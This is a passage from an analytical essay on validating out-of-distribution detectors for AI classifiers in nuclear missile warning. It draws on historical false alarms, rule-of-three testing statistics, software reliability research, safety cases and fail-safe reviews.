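|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echoes, 1960 | The data: strong echoes with no origin or impact point | OOD detector or motion check | A telephone check, since the site had no tracking radar | A check of the radar, and Khrushchev's presence in New York |
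| Exercise data, 1979 | The context: a massive attack in a calm period | Cross-check with raw sensor data | Much the same conference, perhaps with fewer aircraft launched | Blank satellite and radar data |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | The data: random counts that differed between centres | Detector or error check on the messages, but not on the sensors | Bomber crews start engines under the standing rule | Blank sensor data and inconsistent counts |
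| Sunlight, 1983 | The lighting, and an attack of only five missiles | Motion check or sun-angle rule, perhaps an OOD detector | Higher commanders assess it, probably without launching | Petrov's judgement, with radar later showing nothing |
| Research rocket, 1995 | The context: one missile heading away from Russia | List of announced launches | Leaders wait and track the rocket | Its path, and satellites that showed no other launches |

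An OOD detector on the sensor data looks clearly useful in one case and possibly useful in another. Cross-checks did more to expose the false warnings, and officers can understand them without interpreting a score. But in most of these incidents, people became suspicious early. By Brown's account, they recognised the false indication in June 1980 within two to three minutes. An automatic flag would mainly have helped by attaching the doubt to the first report, before other commands started to act on it.

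### What the record leaves out

Every method in the table looks better in hindsight. Once the cause of a false warning is public, it is easy to name a check that would have caught it, as with the 2s of 1980 or the sun angle of 1983. In a fair test, engineers would choose their detectors before they knew what would go wrong. The closest thing to such a test was the program installed between 3 and 6 June 1980, which failed to catch the recurrence of a fault from only days earlier.

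The five cases are also a small and unusual selection. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about missile detections and sensor changes in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents in that period led to the more senior threat assessment conference. Two of those four seldom appear in lists of false alarms:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. The White House aide who took the call found it "chilling", according to National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.
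- On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise produced four real launches, and the early track of one was consistent with an impact in the United States. An OOD detector might well have accepted it as a familiar missile, which it was.

Later failures are harder to study. GAO told Congress in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped", even though NORAD had addressed the earlier problems.

Secrecy leaves other gaps in the record. Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had its own training-tape accident in the 1970s, about which almost nothing is public. Sources also disagree about whether Petrov stopped the alarm. Forden writes that he refused to pass it on, while Podvig writes that the computer sent it up automatically, so Petrov could only call his superiors and insist it was false.

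Historians disagree about which false alarm prompted an aide to telephone the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and tell him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the time of the call better, since the 1979 alarm came shortly before 9 a.m. and the 1980 alarm came at 2:26 a.m.

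The most serious limitation of these cases is that all five warnings were false, so they can show only whether a method would have prevented a false alarm. A system that labelled every input "no attack" would have been right all five times, and a detector that flagged every input as out-of-distribution would have caught all five. The record does not show how often the same cross-checks, thresholds and doubts would have led officers to dismiss a real attack.

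## How much testing would show that the safeguard works

Even if an out-of-distribution detector had flagged all five historical false warnings, it could still miss almost half of all unfamiliar events. Five successes are too few to rule that out. Showing that a detector misses very few unfamiliar events requires testing it on thousands of them, and a warning centre may see only a handful in a year.

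### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses a share p of unfamiliar events, and missing one event does not change its chance of missing the next. Its chance of catching n events in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a series of n trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

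Showing that the detector misses at most one in 1,000 unfamiliar events takes a test of about 3,000 such events with no misses. If the detector misses one, the test needs about 4,700 events to support the same claim, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

The table uses the exact formula. Its last column keeps the earlier assumption that one hard unfamiliar event arrives each month.

| Unfamiliar events, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Time to collect them |
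|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 24 | 12% | 2 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

The top row applies to the five historical cases. A detector that flagged all five could have a true detection rate as low as 55%. The real record would probably have been worse, since a detector on the sensor data looks clearly useful in only one of the five. One success in five is compatible with any detection rate from about 1% to 66%. Even these ranges assume a random sample of unfamiliar events, but these five are the ones that became public.

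Needless abstentions are much easier to measure than misses. At 10,000 hot spots a day, one day of routine data would be enough to estimate the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags to within about half a percentage point, if the inputs were independent. A developer could therefore report a precise rate of needless flags while having little more than a guess at the miss rate.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

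Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli consider software that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

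Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not reduce the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers remove them early, leaving faults that rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system, 12 times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years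 of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a given time without failing should give it even odds of running that long again. On this reasoning, ten years without a false alarm would justify only 50% confidence in another ten.

A warning system might have a less demanding target than an airliner, such as one false report of attack per century. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 years of operation without a false report, or about 1.1 billion hot spots. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can work for a slow system that engineers can test much faster than it runs in service. A classifier that took a tenth of a second per recording could process 1.1 billion of them in three and a half years, or in 13 days on 100 computers, but nobody has 300 years of recordings to test it on.

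Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that this work set no single limit on how low a failure rate testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They reject some readers' interpretation that testing can never establish a rate below about one in 10,000. They still conclude that for some systems, the required reliability is beyond anything engineers can demonstrate before use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges the same difficulty, even though it recommends statistical testing.

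### Nobody can draw a fair sample

Those calculations assume that the test inputs represent the inputs the system will receive in service. Airlines can roughly meet this condition by recording ordinary flights, but nobody can meet it for unfamiliar events, because nobody knows which kinds exist or how often each will occur.

Suppose a test set covers the kinds of event that make up 90% of all unfamiliar events, and the detector catches all 3,000 examples. The rule of three then limits its miss rate on those kinds to 0.1%. But the detector might miss all of the other 10%, so its overall miss rate could be just over 10%. In practice, engineers can't calculate this overall limit from the test, because they don't know what share of unfamiliar events the test set covers.

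Thousands of similar frames from one broken sensor count as little more than a single trial. Events lose their value as tests once engineers have used them to adjust the detector. An enemy who learned which events were in the test set could design a weapon or a deception that resembled none of them.

### Ways to manage with fewer real events

Engineers can create unfamiliar inputs by injecting faults. They can blank out part of an image, delay a message, or replace zeros with 2s as the failing chip did in 1980, and run thousands of variations on an offline copy of the system. These tests are cheap and worth doing. They would show whether the detector catches the faults people have thought of, and whether an "undecided" label reaches the officer's screen. But radar echoes from the Moon caused the false alarm in Greenland because nobody had thought of them, and a fault-injection test would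 probably have left them out for the same reason.

Simulation extends this to missiles and attacks that nobody has recorded. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made far larger tests possible, but argued that the doubt then shifts to the software that generates the test inputs and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. If a simulator gives every new missile a plume that is slightly too bright, a detector can catch all 3,000 simulated missiles and miss the real one. As the radar experiments showed, such errors are hard to predict.

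Running the new classifier and detector silently beside the existing system avoids the need for simulated data. They receive live data and record what they would have reported, while officers continue to use the old system. Over a few months, this would give a good estimate of how often the detector abstains needlessly and reveal problems with new satellites or launch sites. It would reveal much less about misses. If the detector caught all 12 unfamiliar events in a year, a miss rate as high as 22% would still be plausible. To find misses, analysts would also have to examine the events that the detector did not flag. With 1,000 routine events a day, they would have to search about 30,000 events for each hard unfamiliar one.

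Updates add to the testing needed, because a changed sensor or a retrained model is in effect a new system. Suppose the count restarted with each new batch of satellites, every two years. At one unfamiliar event a month, silent running would cover only 24 events between batches, too few to show a miss rate below about 12% even if the safeguard missed none of them. Engineers could carry over some of the earlier evidence if the change were small, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of how similar two software products are. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired system needs another long run before anyone can be confident in it.

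Prior evidence can also replace part of the test. If what engineers already know about a detector were worth 1,000 caught events, they would need about 2,000 more to support a miss rate of one in 1,000. If it were worth 2,900, another 100 would be enough, but nearly all of their confidence would come from what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million must essentially have believed that at the start.

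A developer's good record is weak evidence that its next product will meet its target. If ten earlier products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a one in 12 chance that the next one will miss its target, even if it is similar to the earlier ones.

Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. Engineers might prove that the software never turns "undecided" into "no attack", or that it never reports an attack unless two separate modules agree. Littlewood and Strigini describe proofs of the second kind as a way to make a system easier to assess. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and nobody can write one that covers every event that might look like a missile.

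### Multiplying the layers

Combining several layers of protection might reduce the number of test events needed to well below 3,000. Suppose that a detector, a cross-check against raw sensor data and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous unfamiliar events. If their misses are independent, only one event in 1,000 gets past all three. Showing that a single layer misses at most 10% takes 29 events, provided it catches them all, so 87 tests would seem to be enough for the three layers.

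This saving depends entirely on the layers missing events independently, but they can miss the same events, just as the models in an ensemble can make the same errors. If every layer misses the same 1 in 100 unfamiliar events, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, yet a test with 29 events would have a 75% chance of including none of them.

Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot easily establish that programs fail independently. In one of their examples, each of three programs fails about once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. To show that few events get past all the layers together, engineers would still have to send thousands of events through the whole system.

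Layers are still worth having. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different programs improves reliability somewhat. Physical separation supports a stronger case for independent failures than separate programming does. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that hardware components fail independently if they have separate housings, separate power supplies and enough shielding. A cross-check that receives raw satellite data over its own link has some of this protection, though both routes still start at the same satellite.

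Another option is to depend less on the miss rate for unfamiliar events, which engineers cannot measure accurately. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, recommends designs whose reliability does not depend on such quantities. A government that would not launch on a warning alone depends on the miss rate far less than one that might.

### What a safety case adds

Engineers in other dangerous industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, explain how OOD detection fits into one. Their main examples are vehicles and robots, but most of the steps would apply to a warning classifier:

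1. Engineers define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain, and derive safety requirements for each component. For the detector, these should be measurable, such as a maximum rate of flags on familiar inputs at a given detection rate. "A robust OOD detector" is not a requirement that anyone can test.
2. They use detectors to look for gaps and wrongly included examples in the training data.
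3. Independent testers check the trained model. How often the detector flags inputs, and how accurately, can be part of the criteria for accepting the system.
4. In service, the detector monitors live inputs. A flag may call in a person or switch the system to a safer mode, and the operators record any event that contradicts the safety case.
5. If conditions change, engineers return to the first step and update the argument as well as the model.

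Writing a safety case for missile warning would expose weaknesses that a single test score doesn't show. The case would have to state the detector's miss rate, the evidence for it, who receives an abstention, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if time runs out. Exercises could test several of these claims, but the miss rate would have the least support.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a good score as proof of safety. A system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%, and an input can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. They also doubt that statistical testing can cover the "long tail" of rare situations. They note that few studies have checked OOD detectors in safety-critical settings.

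A safety case covers only the operational design domain. The maker of a self-driving car can exclude snow from that domain and have the car pull over when it starts to snow, but a missile warning centre can't exclude an attack with a new weapon, because that is among the events it most needs to detect. The safety case could list the classifier's performance in such an attack as unknown, but officers would still have to act on its output.

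### What reviews of nuclear systems would check

Governments could demand such evidence through an existing procedure, the fail-safe review. This is an independent examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that includes use caused by a false warning of attack. In 2024 the United States completed its first such review in more than 30 years and, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, briefed Congress on the results. NTI has since held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

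NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for a new generation of reviews that account for AI. In it, Isabelle Williams says governments should find out where and how their nuclear systems use AI and what new vulnerabilities this creates. Williams also questions three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. The arithmetic of rare events strongly supports the doubt about testing.

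The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) proposes that testing of AI in nuclear-related systems cover reliability, false alarms, manipulation by an adversary, cybersecurity, model drift, and the performance of people and AI together in realistic conditions. It also proposes that a tool approved for a supporting role be tested and authorised again before anyone uses it for a more dangerous one. The report followed a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, but it offers these proposals for discussion and not as the participants' agreed position.

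The list does not mention abstention or unfamiliar inputs. The closest item is model drift, which usually means a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but a new missile can appear or a sensor can break without any drift. Elsewhere the Federation of American Scientists names anomaly detection as a lower-risk use of AI. That means using AI to find unusual things in the world, which is different from checking whether an input is too unusual for the AI itself.

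Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is more optimistic in an essay in the same publication. He argues that AI could speed up warning by combining sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence on an adversary's readiness. He considers the added risk of a false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of existing semi-automated systems. Silent running could test that judgment for routine events, because both systems would receive the same data and reviewers could compare their errors. Neither system has a long enough record with unfamiliar events to support such a comparison.

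Reviewers could ask for counts instead of a single detection score. They would need to know how many kinds of unfamiliar event the developers tested, how many events of each kind the detector caught at the threshold officers will use, and what the next stage did with every "undecided" result. Developers would have to supply new counts whenever the satellites or the model changed.
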